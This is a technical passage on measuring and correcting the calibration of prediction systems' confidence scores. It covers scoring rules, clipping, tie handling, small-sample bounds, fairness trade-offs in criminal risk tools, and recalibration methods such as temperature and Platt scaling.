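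A Brier score of 0.170 means little without a baseline. The most useful baseline is a program that ignores the cases and gives every ruling the same confidence. If it always reports 0.80, its penalty is 0.04 for each of the 72 right rulings and 0.64 for each of the 18 wrong ones. The average is 0.16, which is better than the system's score. Nobody knows the 80% accuracy in advance, but a rough estimate is enough, since any constant between 0.70 and 0.90 scores better than 0.170.

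### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score does not show why the constant wins. For that, the tester can split it:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each score and the share right at that score. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each score and the share right overall, so it measures how well the scores sort the rulings into more and less reliable ones. Outcome uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong, and it doesn't depend on the scores. For the 90 rulings,

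- miscalibration = (40 × 0.15² + 30 × 0.10² + 20 × 0²) / 90 = 0.0133
- resolution = (40 × 0.05² + 30 × 0² + 20 × 0.10²) / 90 = 0.0033
- outcome uncertainty = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.

The sum is 0.0133 − 0.0033 + 0.16 = 0.17. A constant confidence of 0.80 has no miscalibration and no resolution, which leaves 0.16. The system does worse than the constant because its miscalibration is four times as large as its resolution. Correcting the miscalibration completely would remove the 0.0133 and lower the sum to 0.157, only slightly better than the constant. Overconfidence is therefore a smaller problem than the system's low resolution, which means its confidence levels barely distinguish the rulings that are likely to be wrong.

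The weather forecasts in Dimitriadis and colleagues' study show that a respected system can lose to a constant too.

| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same, after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
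| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European centre's forecast was worse than always reporting the average frequency of rain, which would have scored 0.244. But it had better resolution than the past frequencies, so it contained useful information even though its probabilities were miscalibrated. The correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the resolution.

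The split is exact if each group contains a single score. But *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when every case has a different score, miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, however good the system is, because each score is compared only with the outcome of its own case. Grouping the scores avoids this, but the three parts then describe the grouped scores instead of the original ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues take the frequencies from the isotonic fit, which makes the split exact for any scores and ensures that none of the three parts is negative.

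Some of the error counted as outcome uncertainty may be avoidable. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case. The outcome occurs in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and a system gives both a score of 0.5. The system is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, all of which counts as outcome uncertainty in the usual split. Yet 0.16 of that comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds, and a forecaster who used the difference could achieve a Brier score of 0.09. The outcome uncertainty of 0.16 in the legal example is not a lower limit either. If the 18 wrong rulings were exactly those that depended on a time limit, a system that based its scores on that fact alone could reach a Brier score of 0.

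### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. Under an improper rule, a developer can lower a system's penalty by making its confidence scores less accurate.

Let p be the true probability that a ruling is right and x the score that the system reports. The expected Brier penalty is

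p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on x, and the square is smallest at x = p, so the Brier score is proper. The square is also the amount a false report adds to the expected penalty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a belief of 0.6. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24, and a report of 0.65 raises it to 0.2425.

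The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. It is the same log loss that developers minimise when they train classifiers. If the true probability is p and the system reports x, the expected score is −p ln(x) − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives a short proof that the log score is proper. The slope of the expected score is (x − p) / (x(1 − x)), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest when x equals p.

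Absolute error, the plain distance between score and outcome, looks like a more natural choice than either. Its expected value is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x.

As *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) points out, this is a straight line in x, so it has no minimum in the middle. If p is above one half, the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1. In Predd and colleagues' example, raising the report from 0.6 to 0.65 lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and reporting 1 lowers it to 0.40. *Properization* (2018) also classes the rule as improper and notes that it corresponds to mean absolute error.

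On the 90 rulings, absolute error reverses the order of three sets of scores:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| The system's own | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.247 |
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.320 |

A developer who selected the version with the lowest absolute error would get a system that claims certainty in every case. Anyone tracing the cause of extreme scores should therefore ask which measure the developer used to choose between versions.

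The ECE has a different weakness as a target, because always reporting 0.80 brings it to 0 even though a constant cannot distinguish between cases. Plain accuracy is proper in a weak sense, because an honest report never scores worse than a false one. But it depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

Predd and colleagues also prove that when a system's probabilities contradict each other, some consistent set of probabilities would receive a lower total penalty whatever the outcome. Suppose a system gives a violation a probability of 0.80 in one conversation and no violation 0.50 in another. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1. The sum of the two Brier penalties then falls from 0.29 to 0.245 if the court finds a violation, and from 0.89 to 0.845 if it does not. The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule and every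 kind of contradiction, including giving a violation of Article 10 a higher probability than a violation of at least one article.

### The log score and clipping

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong ruling is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.90, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. At 1.00 it is −ln(0), which is infinite, and one such ruling makes the average infinite however good the rest are. The example has six such rulings, plus seven right rulings with a stored score of 0. Predd and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule can be infinite only for a forecast that is both certain and wrong.

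Software avoids infinity by clipping, which means replacing any probability below a small limit with the limit itself, and usually treating the top of the scale in the same way. The limit then determines the penalty. *RCProb* uses 10⁻¹⁵, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶, and *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, uses 0.001. Applied to the 90 rulings with real scores, these limits give very different results:

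| Clipping limit | Penalty for one wrong ruling at 1.00 | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | infinite |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 2.62 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 1.24 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.63 |

With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the six wrong rulings at 1.00 account for 88% of the total. The limit can also change which of two systems scores better. A program that always reports 0.50 has a log score of 0.69, which is worse than the legal system's score when the tester clips at 0.01 but better when the tester clips at 0.001. If a system reports 0 or 1, its log score therefore can't be interpreted without the clipping limit. A program that always reports 0.80 has a log score of 0.50, which is better than the legal system's score under every limit in the table.

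Clipping can also make the log score improper. *AlphaBet* describes this risk when the software limits only the penalty and leaves a report of 1 unchanged. Suppose the software caps the penalty at 4.6, which is −ln 0.01, and a ruling has a 2% chance of being wrong. An honest report of 0.98 has an expected penalty of 0.098, while a report of 1 has a lower one, 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.092, because the cap makes the penalty for the rare mistake too small. If the software also changes the 1 to 0.99, its expected penalty rises to 0.102, and the honest report scores better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves that when reports are clipped at both ends, the best report is the true probability if it lies within the limits, and the nearest limit if it does not.

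Errors in the reference answers have their largest effect here. If a clerk records one outcome wrongly and the system had correctly scored that ruling at 1.00, the system receives a penalty of 34.5. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyses a model in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of outcomes is mislabelled. With 2% of labels wrong, even a forecaster who knew every true probability would get a better log score by never going below 3.8% or above 96.2%. Xu and colleagues reported inconsistent violation records in about 2% of Strasbourg cases. A developer who tunes a system on such data may produce scores that are slightly too cautious.

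The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for a single ruling is never more than 1. However, it hardly distinguishes degrees of extreme confidence. The penalty for a wrong ruling is 0.980 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.9998 at 0.9999, even though the higher confidence implies a hundred times fewer mistakes. The log score is the better measure if people will act on the difference between 99% and 99.99%, but the Brier score is safer if the extremes are mostly rounding or missing values.

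### Tied scores

Ranking measures such as AUROC depend on how ties are counted when a system uses few distinct scores. AUROC compares each right ruling with each wrong one, which makes 72 × 18 = 1,296 pairs in the example, and a third of these are ties. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.593. Counting ties as full successes gives 0.759, and counting them as failures gives 0.426. Software that sorts the cases and breaks ties by their order in the file can return any value between those two extremes.

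The effect is larger for the accuracy-rejection curve, which testers use when a system may leave uncertain cases to a person. The tester rejects the cases with the lowest scores first and plots the accuracy on the remaining ones. The area under the curve summarises the result, and a larger area is better. With three distinct scores, the curve has only three real points before the system rejects everything:

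- With no cases rejected, accuracy is 80%.
- Rejecting the 20 cases at 0.70 raises it to 82.9%.
- Rejecting the 30 cases at 0.90 as well raises it to 85%.

By convention, accuracy is 100% once the system rejects every case. The tester must still choose how to connect the points. Straight lines give an area of 0.872, and steps, which hold each value until the next real threshold, give 0.832. The program that always reports 0.80 has no threshold between accepting everything and rejecting everything, so a straight line from 80% to 100% includes accuracies that it could not achieve at any threshold. That line gives the program an area of 0.90, higher than the system's 0.872, while a step gives it 0.80, lower than the system's 0.832.

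*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same reversal in real data. It tests five ways of getting a confidence score from the language model Qwen3-32B on four non-legal text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

| Confidence score | Area with straight lines | Rank | Area with steps | Rank |
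|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, with two candidate answers | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over several answers | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Agreement among four answers can take only a few values, and it fell from first place to last. Token probability has almost no ties, and its area did not change. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected published code and found that many studies use straight lines. They recommend steps, which is right for a system with a fixed threshold. If a court randomly rejected half of the cases tied at 0.70, which it could do, the straight lines between the real thresholds would be nearly accurate. The last line, up to 100%, would still be fictitious, and it accounts for most of the difference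 in the legal example.

Ties also limit the user's choice of rejection threshold. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and more than half were exactly 95. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues broke the ties by weighting each possible digit of the stated number by its token probability. This turned the eight values into 630 and reduced the rejections needed for 98% to 28.1%. It did not make the model less overconfident, and the average ECE across the four tasks barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

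### What to report together

Measures can rank systems differently even when nobody has made a mistake. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to pick the correct one of two AI-written answers and state their confidence. Four of the models illustrate this. Lower is better in every column, and the largest gap is the gap for the worst single group.

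| Model | ECE | Largest gap | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.118 | 0.635 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.121 | 0.400 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 0.310 | 0.650 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.362 | 0.502 | 0.37 | 1.03 |

Qwen3-235B has a slightly lower ECE than DeepSeek-R1 but does worse on every other measure. R1-Distill-Llama has a better Brier score than DeepSeek-V3 but a worse log score, probably because it was nearly certain about more of its wrong answers. Comparing the models with a constant forecast is more informative than these rankings. Always reporting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and ten of the 14 models did worse.

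A useful report therefore starts with the table of scores, counts and shares right, from which a reader can recompute everything else when there are few distinct scores. It then gives the ECE with its groups, the Brier score with its version and the result for a constant, the log score with its clipping limit, and AUROC with its treatment of ties. Each figure also needs a margin of error. For the invented system, the figures are:

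| Measure | All 100 cases | 90 cases with real scores | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 80% | Everything about the scores |
| Average score minus accuracy | 0.02 | 0.10 | Errors in opposite directions |
| ECE, one group per score | 0.16 | 0.10 | Whether the scores separate right from wrong rulings |
| Largest gap | 0.70 | 0.15 | How few cases may be behind it |
| Brier score | 0.223 | 0.170 | Whether calibration, ranking or the mix of outcomes is responsible |
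| Log score, clipped at 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.63 | How much of it depends on the clipping limit |
| AUROC, ties count half | 0.599 | 0.593 | The size of the scores |

The missing values make the average score look almost perfect and barely change AUROC, but they are easy to see in the largest gap. It is correct to exclude them from the calibration figures as long as the report still includes them. The system was right in 70% of the ten cases without a score and 80% of the others, so a vendor who dropped those ten without saying so would also have raised the reported accuracy.

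## Sample size, rare outcomes and differences between groups

A system that makes no errors in 40 test cases could still have a true error rate of 7%. Every calibration measure is an estimate from a limited number of rulings, and that number shrinks quickly when a tester looks at a single score, a rare outcome or one group of people.

### What an error-free test proves

Suppose a system's true error rate is r. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n of them right is (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester can reject any error rate that would make a clean record very unlikely, which usually means a chance below 5%. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so

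upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system makes no errors in 40 test cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its error rate is 7.2%. Over many tests, a bound calculated this way falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time.

The bound is roughly 3/n, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. It takes 59 error-free cases to support a claim of "at most 5% errors", 299 for "at most 1%", and 2,995 for "at most 0.1%". Saka's 1,000 Strasbourg cases are therefore too few to confirm a score of 99.9%, even if the system gave every case that score and was always right. Refuting such a score is much easier, because if it is calibrated, the chance of two or more errors in 100 rulings is only about 0.5%.

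The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, extends this reasoning to tests with errors. If the system made k errors, the bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance. For one error in 40 cases, it solves

(1 − r)⁴⁰ + 40r(1 − r)³⁹ = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no errors, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is 11.3%, although the observed error rate is 2.5%.

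| Test cases | Upper bound, no errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A single error raises the number of cases needed to show an error rate of at most 1% from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the record looks good will get a bound that is too low. Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If one judgment decides four claims by the same worker, a misreading of the facts may make all four predictions wrong.

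### The rare class in the Strasbourg cases

Saka used the exact binomial bound to decide which cases a system could rule on without review, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% for "violation" and "no violation" separately. Saka split the 1,000 cases in half at random, set the thresholds on one half, checked the error rate on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The error rate should have exceeded 5% in no more than 5% of the splits. It did so in 1.5% of the splits for "violation" but in 46% for "no violation".

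Saka blames the small number of "no violation" cases. The whole set had about 102, so each half had about 51, which is inconsistent with Saka's figure of about 75. Even if the system had been right on all 51, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 5.7%, above the promised limit. Saka also states that 25 error-free cases give a bound of 7%, but the same formula gives 11.3%.

The failure rate was also 46% on the smaller sample of 200 cases. That sample already contained 100 cases without a violation, which makes the match less surprising. Going from 200 cases to 1,000 added about 798 violations and only two non-violations. At this base rate, a tester would need about 2,900 cases from an ordinary docket to collect 299 non-violations.

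A shortage of cases does not fully explain why the guarantee failed. When cases are few, the bound is high, so a system that applies it correctly should decline to rule. One possible cause is how the thresholds were chosen. The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but Saka's method searched for the thresholds that let the system decide the most cases, and such a search favours thresholds that passed by chance.

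The check itself may also be the cause, if it covers too few cases. Suppose the true error rate is 4%, which is within the limit, and the system rules "no violation" in 15 cases in the second half. The chance of at least one error is 46%, and a single error would put the observed rate at 6.7%, above the limit. The system would therefore appear to exceed the limit in nearly half the splits, even though its true error rate is within it. Reporting the number of cases behind each split would show which explanation is right.

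### Why most flags for violence are wrong

This problem is harder for risk tools, because some of the outcomes they predict are rare and the tools separate people only moderately well. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines flags that mark a defendant as a high risk for violence before trial. In most American jurisdictions, police rearrest 2–5% of released defendants for a violent felony in that period.

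By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flag is right equal the base-rate odds times the flag's likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is the share of people later arrested for a violent crime who were flagged, divided by the share of everyone else who was flagged.

If 3% of defendants are rearrested for violence, a group of 1,000 will include 30 who are rearrested and 970 who are not. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 could flag 40% of the 30 and 10% of the 970. It would then flag 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught those 12, it could wrongly flag only 12 of the 970, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 32.

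| Base rate | Ratio needed for half the flags to be right | Flags right at a ratio of 2 | At 4 | At 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| 3% | 32 | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 2% | 49 | 4% | 8% | 11% |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. The only direct calculation uses 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom the county had scored with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Of those later arrested for violence, 39.6% had been flagged, compared with 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3. That data set defines violence more broadly, so the base rate was 17.3% and 47% of flagged defendants were later arrested for violence. Applying 4.3 to a base rate of 3% assumes that the tool would distinguish the two groups equally well under the narrower definition.

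For other tools, Pollanen infers the ratio from AUROC, but AUROC does not determine the ratio at any particular cut-off. A stricter cut-off could raise the ratio, but Pollanen notes that the tool would flag very few people and miss most of those who turn violent.

A tool whose flags are usually wrong may still be well calibrated. If it reports an 11% risk for the people it flags, the number is accurate, and a risk nearly four times the base rate may justify closer supervision. The label "high risk" can mislead a judge who takes it to mean "more likely than not". A score of 90% would be wrong, because at this base rate it would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 291. Recalibration cannot supply the missing evidence, because the usual methods change the scores without changing how defendants are ranked.

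The base rates come only from released defendants, and judges may have detained the most dangerous. If the true base rate is higher, more of the flags are right, so the analysis overstates the share that are wrong, although Pollanen calls it conservative. The conclusion still holds if the base rate is doubled from 3% to 6%, because the required ratio is still about 16.

The length of the follow-up period matters too. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released from American federal prisons. Police rearrested 2.0% of the women for violence within one year and 5.5% within three, compared with 7.8% and 18.9% of the men. Extending the period from one year to three lowers the ratio needed for half the flags to be right from 49 to 17 for women, and from 12 to 4.3 for men. Pollanen's argument is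 strong for narrow definitions and short periods, but it does not rule out useful flags for men over three years.

### Missing calibration figures

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies with 597,665 participants. Only two of the studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool that predicts sexual reoffending.

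In one of the two studies, with 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.90 times as many reoffenders as there were (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.07). In the other, with 475 men, the ratio was 1.30 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The smaller study's result is therefore consistent with both a well-calibrated tool and one that predicts almost twice as many reoffenders as there are. Fazel and colleagues also found that studies typically overestimated performance when they were small or had the tool's developers among their authors.

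Forensic psychiatry has the same gap. According to *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, 41 of 50 studies reported only AUROC.

### Calibration within groups

A tool can correctly predict how many defendants will miss court overall and still be wrong about every group. Suppose 1,000 defendants have a score of 30%, and 300 of them miss court. The score is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 200 of the 500 defendants in group A miss court and 100 of the 500 in group B do, the true rates are 40% and 20%. The score is ten percentage points too low for group A and ten points too high for group B, and the errors cancel in the total.

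PATTERN, the federal prison tool that the National Institute of Justice reviewed, overpredicted general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, even though its AUROC was between 0.745 and 0.776, which is high for the field. Prisoners whom the tool places at minimum or low risk can earn five extra days of credit a month towards release, so a score that is too high can keep someone in prison longer.

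General recidivism in that review mostly means rearrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the tool overestimates their actual reoffending by more than the measured amount. The prison bureau is trying to obtain reconviction data, which might remove part of the difference.

Testing each group separately takes many more cases. The review's 40,293 people included only about 98 Asian women. If their rate of violent rearrest within a year was the same as for women in general (2.0%), about two would be rearrested. Even if none were, the upper bound on their rate would be 3.0%, so the result would not show that their risk was lower. Sometimes the test is impossible because courts did not record which group people belonged to. Severson and colleagues could not compare racial groups in New Mexico because race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of their sample.

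### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants in Broward County as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ between the groups, a tool that meets Northpointe's standard cannot also have equal error rates.

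The proof consists of counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, a tool that misses a share m of future reoffenders flags p(1 − m)N people correctly. If a share v of all flags is right, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for each right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

share of non-reoffenders flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same share of correct flags (v) and the same share of missed reoffenders (m) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The table applies these base rates to 1,000 people in each group, with 60% of flags correct and 40% of reoffenders missed in both groups.

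| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 306 | 234 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 42% | 26% |

To lower the 42% to 26%, a developer would have to change one of the other figures in that column. For the first group, either the tool would have to miss 63% of reoffenders instead of 40%, or 71% of its flags would have to be right instead of 60%.

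Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They required calibration within each group. They also required that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Call these two averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate b, so

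b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, which gives b/(1 − b) = x/(1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where y is 1, x is 0 and the division is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can be approximately met only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates.

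Equal base rates make it possible for a tool to meet the conditions together, but do not guarantee that it will. Pollanen gives a hypothetical example in which two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but heavier policing leaves more entries on the records of non-violent people in one group. The same rule is then correct for 64% of the people it flags in the less policed group and 11% in the other. Pollanen also reports that COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants for violence. Heavier policing could explain that gap, but so could a difference in base rates.

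### Replies to the impossibility result

One reply is to require that the score be calibrated and that the decision have equal error rates across groups, as Reich and Vijaykumar do in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). For example, suppose that half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, and that a court flags anyone with a score above 50%.

| | Group A, 1,000 people | Group B, 1,000 people |
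|---|---|---|
| Score of those flagged | 80% (400 of 500 reoffend) | 63% (240 of 380 reoffend) |
| Score of those not flagged | 20% (100 of 500 reoffend) | 10% (60 of 620 reoffend) |
| Reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 20% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the error rates of the flags are equal. But flagged people have an 80% risk in one group and a 63% risk in the other, so a judge who sees only the words "high risk" misses information in the score. Real scores rarely follow this pattern, and a developer might have to discard useful information about one group to create it.

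Pleiss and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), relaxed the requirements by asking only that a weighted sum of the two error rates be equal across groups, but still found a conflict with calibration in most cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier proofs to any finite checklist of fairness criteria.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how large the conflict is. For a score that is calibrated overall, they prove that

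error imbalance + miscalibration within groups = Brier score × difference in group share.

The terms on the left are weighted totals. The last factor is the group's share of people with the outcome minus its share of people without it. In the Broward-style table, the first group makes up 510 of the 900 reoffenders and 490 of the 1,100 others, a difference of 12 percentage points. With a Brier score of 0.20, the total is 0.024. The total is proportional to the Brier score, so a score of 0.10 would halve it.

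A change that leaves the Brier score the same can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while better prediction reduces the total, so accuracy is more valuable than the impossibility proofs alone suggest. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, so errors at particular scores can be large even when the total is small. A tester should also report the gap for each group at each score.

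### Equal reliability in legal text classification

A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still leave one less protected from its errors. *Fairness Beyond Performance* (T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury, 2025) gives an example with eight men and eight women. The system is right about six people in each group, but it is highly confident in its two errors about women and not in its two errors about men. A court that reviewed only low-confidence rulings would miss the errors about women.

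Researchers tested small neural networks on cases from the Strasbourg court, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese courts. One of their measures takes pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction and gives the percentage in which the wrong one has the higher confidence. A perfect system would score 0%, and a system that assigned confidence at random would score 50%.

| Cases | Group | Wrong prediction has higher confidence |
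|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Central and Eastern European states | 10.3% |
| Strasbourg | Other European states | 27.6% |
| Strasbourg | Male applicants | 10.4% |
| Strasbourg | Female applicants | 12.5% |
| Switzerland | Civil law | 18.5% |
| Switzerland | Public law | 33.3% |

The gap between groups of states is much larger than the gap between men and women. Confidence would indicate errors far better in complaints against Central or Eastern European states than in complaints against France. However, the measure covers only ranking, not calibration.

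T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also conclude that networks are often overconfident about the groups with the most training cases. They base this on another measure, the area under a curve of error rates, which seems to grow with the number of cases. In the Chinese data, the area was 1,887 for men and 151 for women, a ratio close to that of their shares of the training cases (92% and 8%). On the pair measure, the two groups were almost equal, at 31.4% and 30.0%.

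Standard methods for reducing bias often narrowed the accuracy gap between groups without making confidence equally reliable. For the Chinese regions, every method reduced the differences in accuracy, but none reduced those in reliability. Training on equal numbers of cases from each group worked better for the Strasbourg cases, where it narrowed the gaps in both accuracy and reliability between groups of states. Starting from a network already trained on legal text lowered the figure for female applicants from 18.2% to 12.5%, but the figure for the other European states stayed at 27.6%.

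## Correcting the scores and choosing which rulings a person must review

Recalibration replaces each raw score with an estimate, based on past cases, of how often rulings with that score are right. It should come after the other repairs, because it can make a software fault look like a calibrated score. In the example of 100 rulings, ten missing values were stored as 0, and seven of those ten rulings were right. A recalibration fitted to all 100 would replace 0 with about 70%, so any case whose answer broke off would then get 70%, whatever the case file contained.

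Developers should first store missing scores as missing, then repair faulty formulas, and recalibrate last. For example, Saka's undamped formula ranked long files below short ones with weaker evidence, and recalibration would not change that order.

Recalibration also needs cases that were not used to train the classifier. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that fitting the correction to the training cases gives scores too close to 0 and 1, because the classifier does better on those cases than on new ones. The final test needs a third set of cases, because an isotonic fit, for example, looks perfectly calibrated on the cases it was fitted to, even if it does badly on others. Saka shows a reliability diagram in which recalibration removes almost the whole gap, but the diagram uses the same cases to which the correction was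 fitted.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score's log-odds by one number, the temperature T:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T.

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer picks the temperature with the lowest log loss on the calibration cases. Guo and colleagues made this method, called temperature scaling, standard for neural networks in 2017. It also works on a commercial system that reveals only its probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that applying it to the probabilities gives the same result as applying it to the network's internal numbers.

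Suppose a system issues 210 rulings with two different scores. With T = 2, the correction amounts to taking the square root of the odds:

| Raw score | Rulings | Right | Odds | Square root | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 110 | 100 (90.9%) | 99 | 9.95 | 0.909 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

The expected calibration error on these cases falls from 0.114 to almost 0, and the log score falls from 0.54 to 0.43. The verdicts stay the same, so the system is still right in 175 of the 210 cases. A single temperature seldom fits real scores this well.

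Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at every temperature, so it cannot correct for a court with a different base rate. It cannot correct an exact 0 or 1 either, because an infinite log-odds divided by T is still infinite. scikit-learn avoids the infinity by adding a tiny constant before it takes the logarithm, but the constant determines the corrected score. At T = 2, a score of 1 becomes 0.999 if the constant is 10⁻⁶ and 0.99999997 if it is 10⁻¹⁵.

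The method also fails if the calibration set contains no errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, which turns every score into certainty. Forty error-free rulings would have this effect, although they are compatible with an error rate of 7%. The simplest way to prevent this is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. Another is to fit the scores to targets slightly below 1 and slightly above 0, as John Platt did in Platt scaling. If all 40 rulings are correct, his target for a correct ruling is 41/42, or 97.6%.

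### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers

Platt scaling adds a shift to the temperature:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b.

The shift b can correct for a different mix of outcomes. The method suits small calibration sets because it fits only two numbers, but it assumes that one smooth curve fits the whole scale.

Isotonic regression makes no such assumption. It uses the same staircase as the isotonic reliability diagram and replaces each score with the height of its step. The scikit-learn documentation recommends it only with more than about 1,000 calibration cases, because it easily fits chance patterns in a small set. It can also create the extreme scores that the developer is trying to remove. If the 12 highest-scoring calibration cases all ended in a violation, the top step is 12/12, and every later case on that step gets a score of exactly 1.

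Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, tested isotonic regression with six classifiers on nine data sets. In every combination, it gave at least one case a probability of 0 or 1 that turned out to be wrong, so its log loss was infinite. They had fitted it to the same cases used to train the classifiers, which makes such errors more likely, but the errors can also occur with a separate calibration set.

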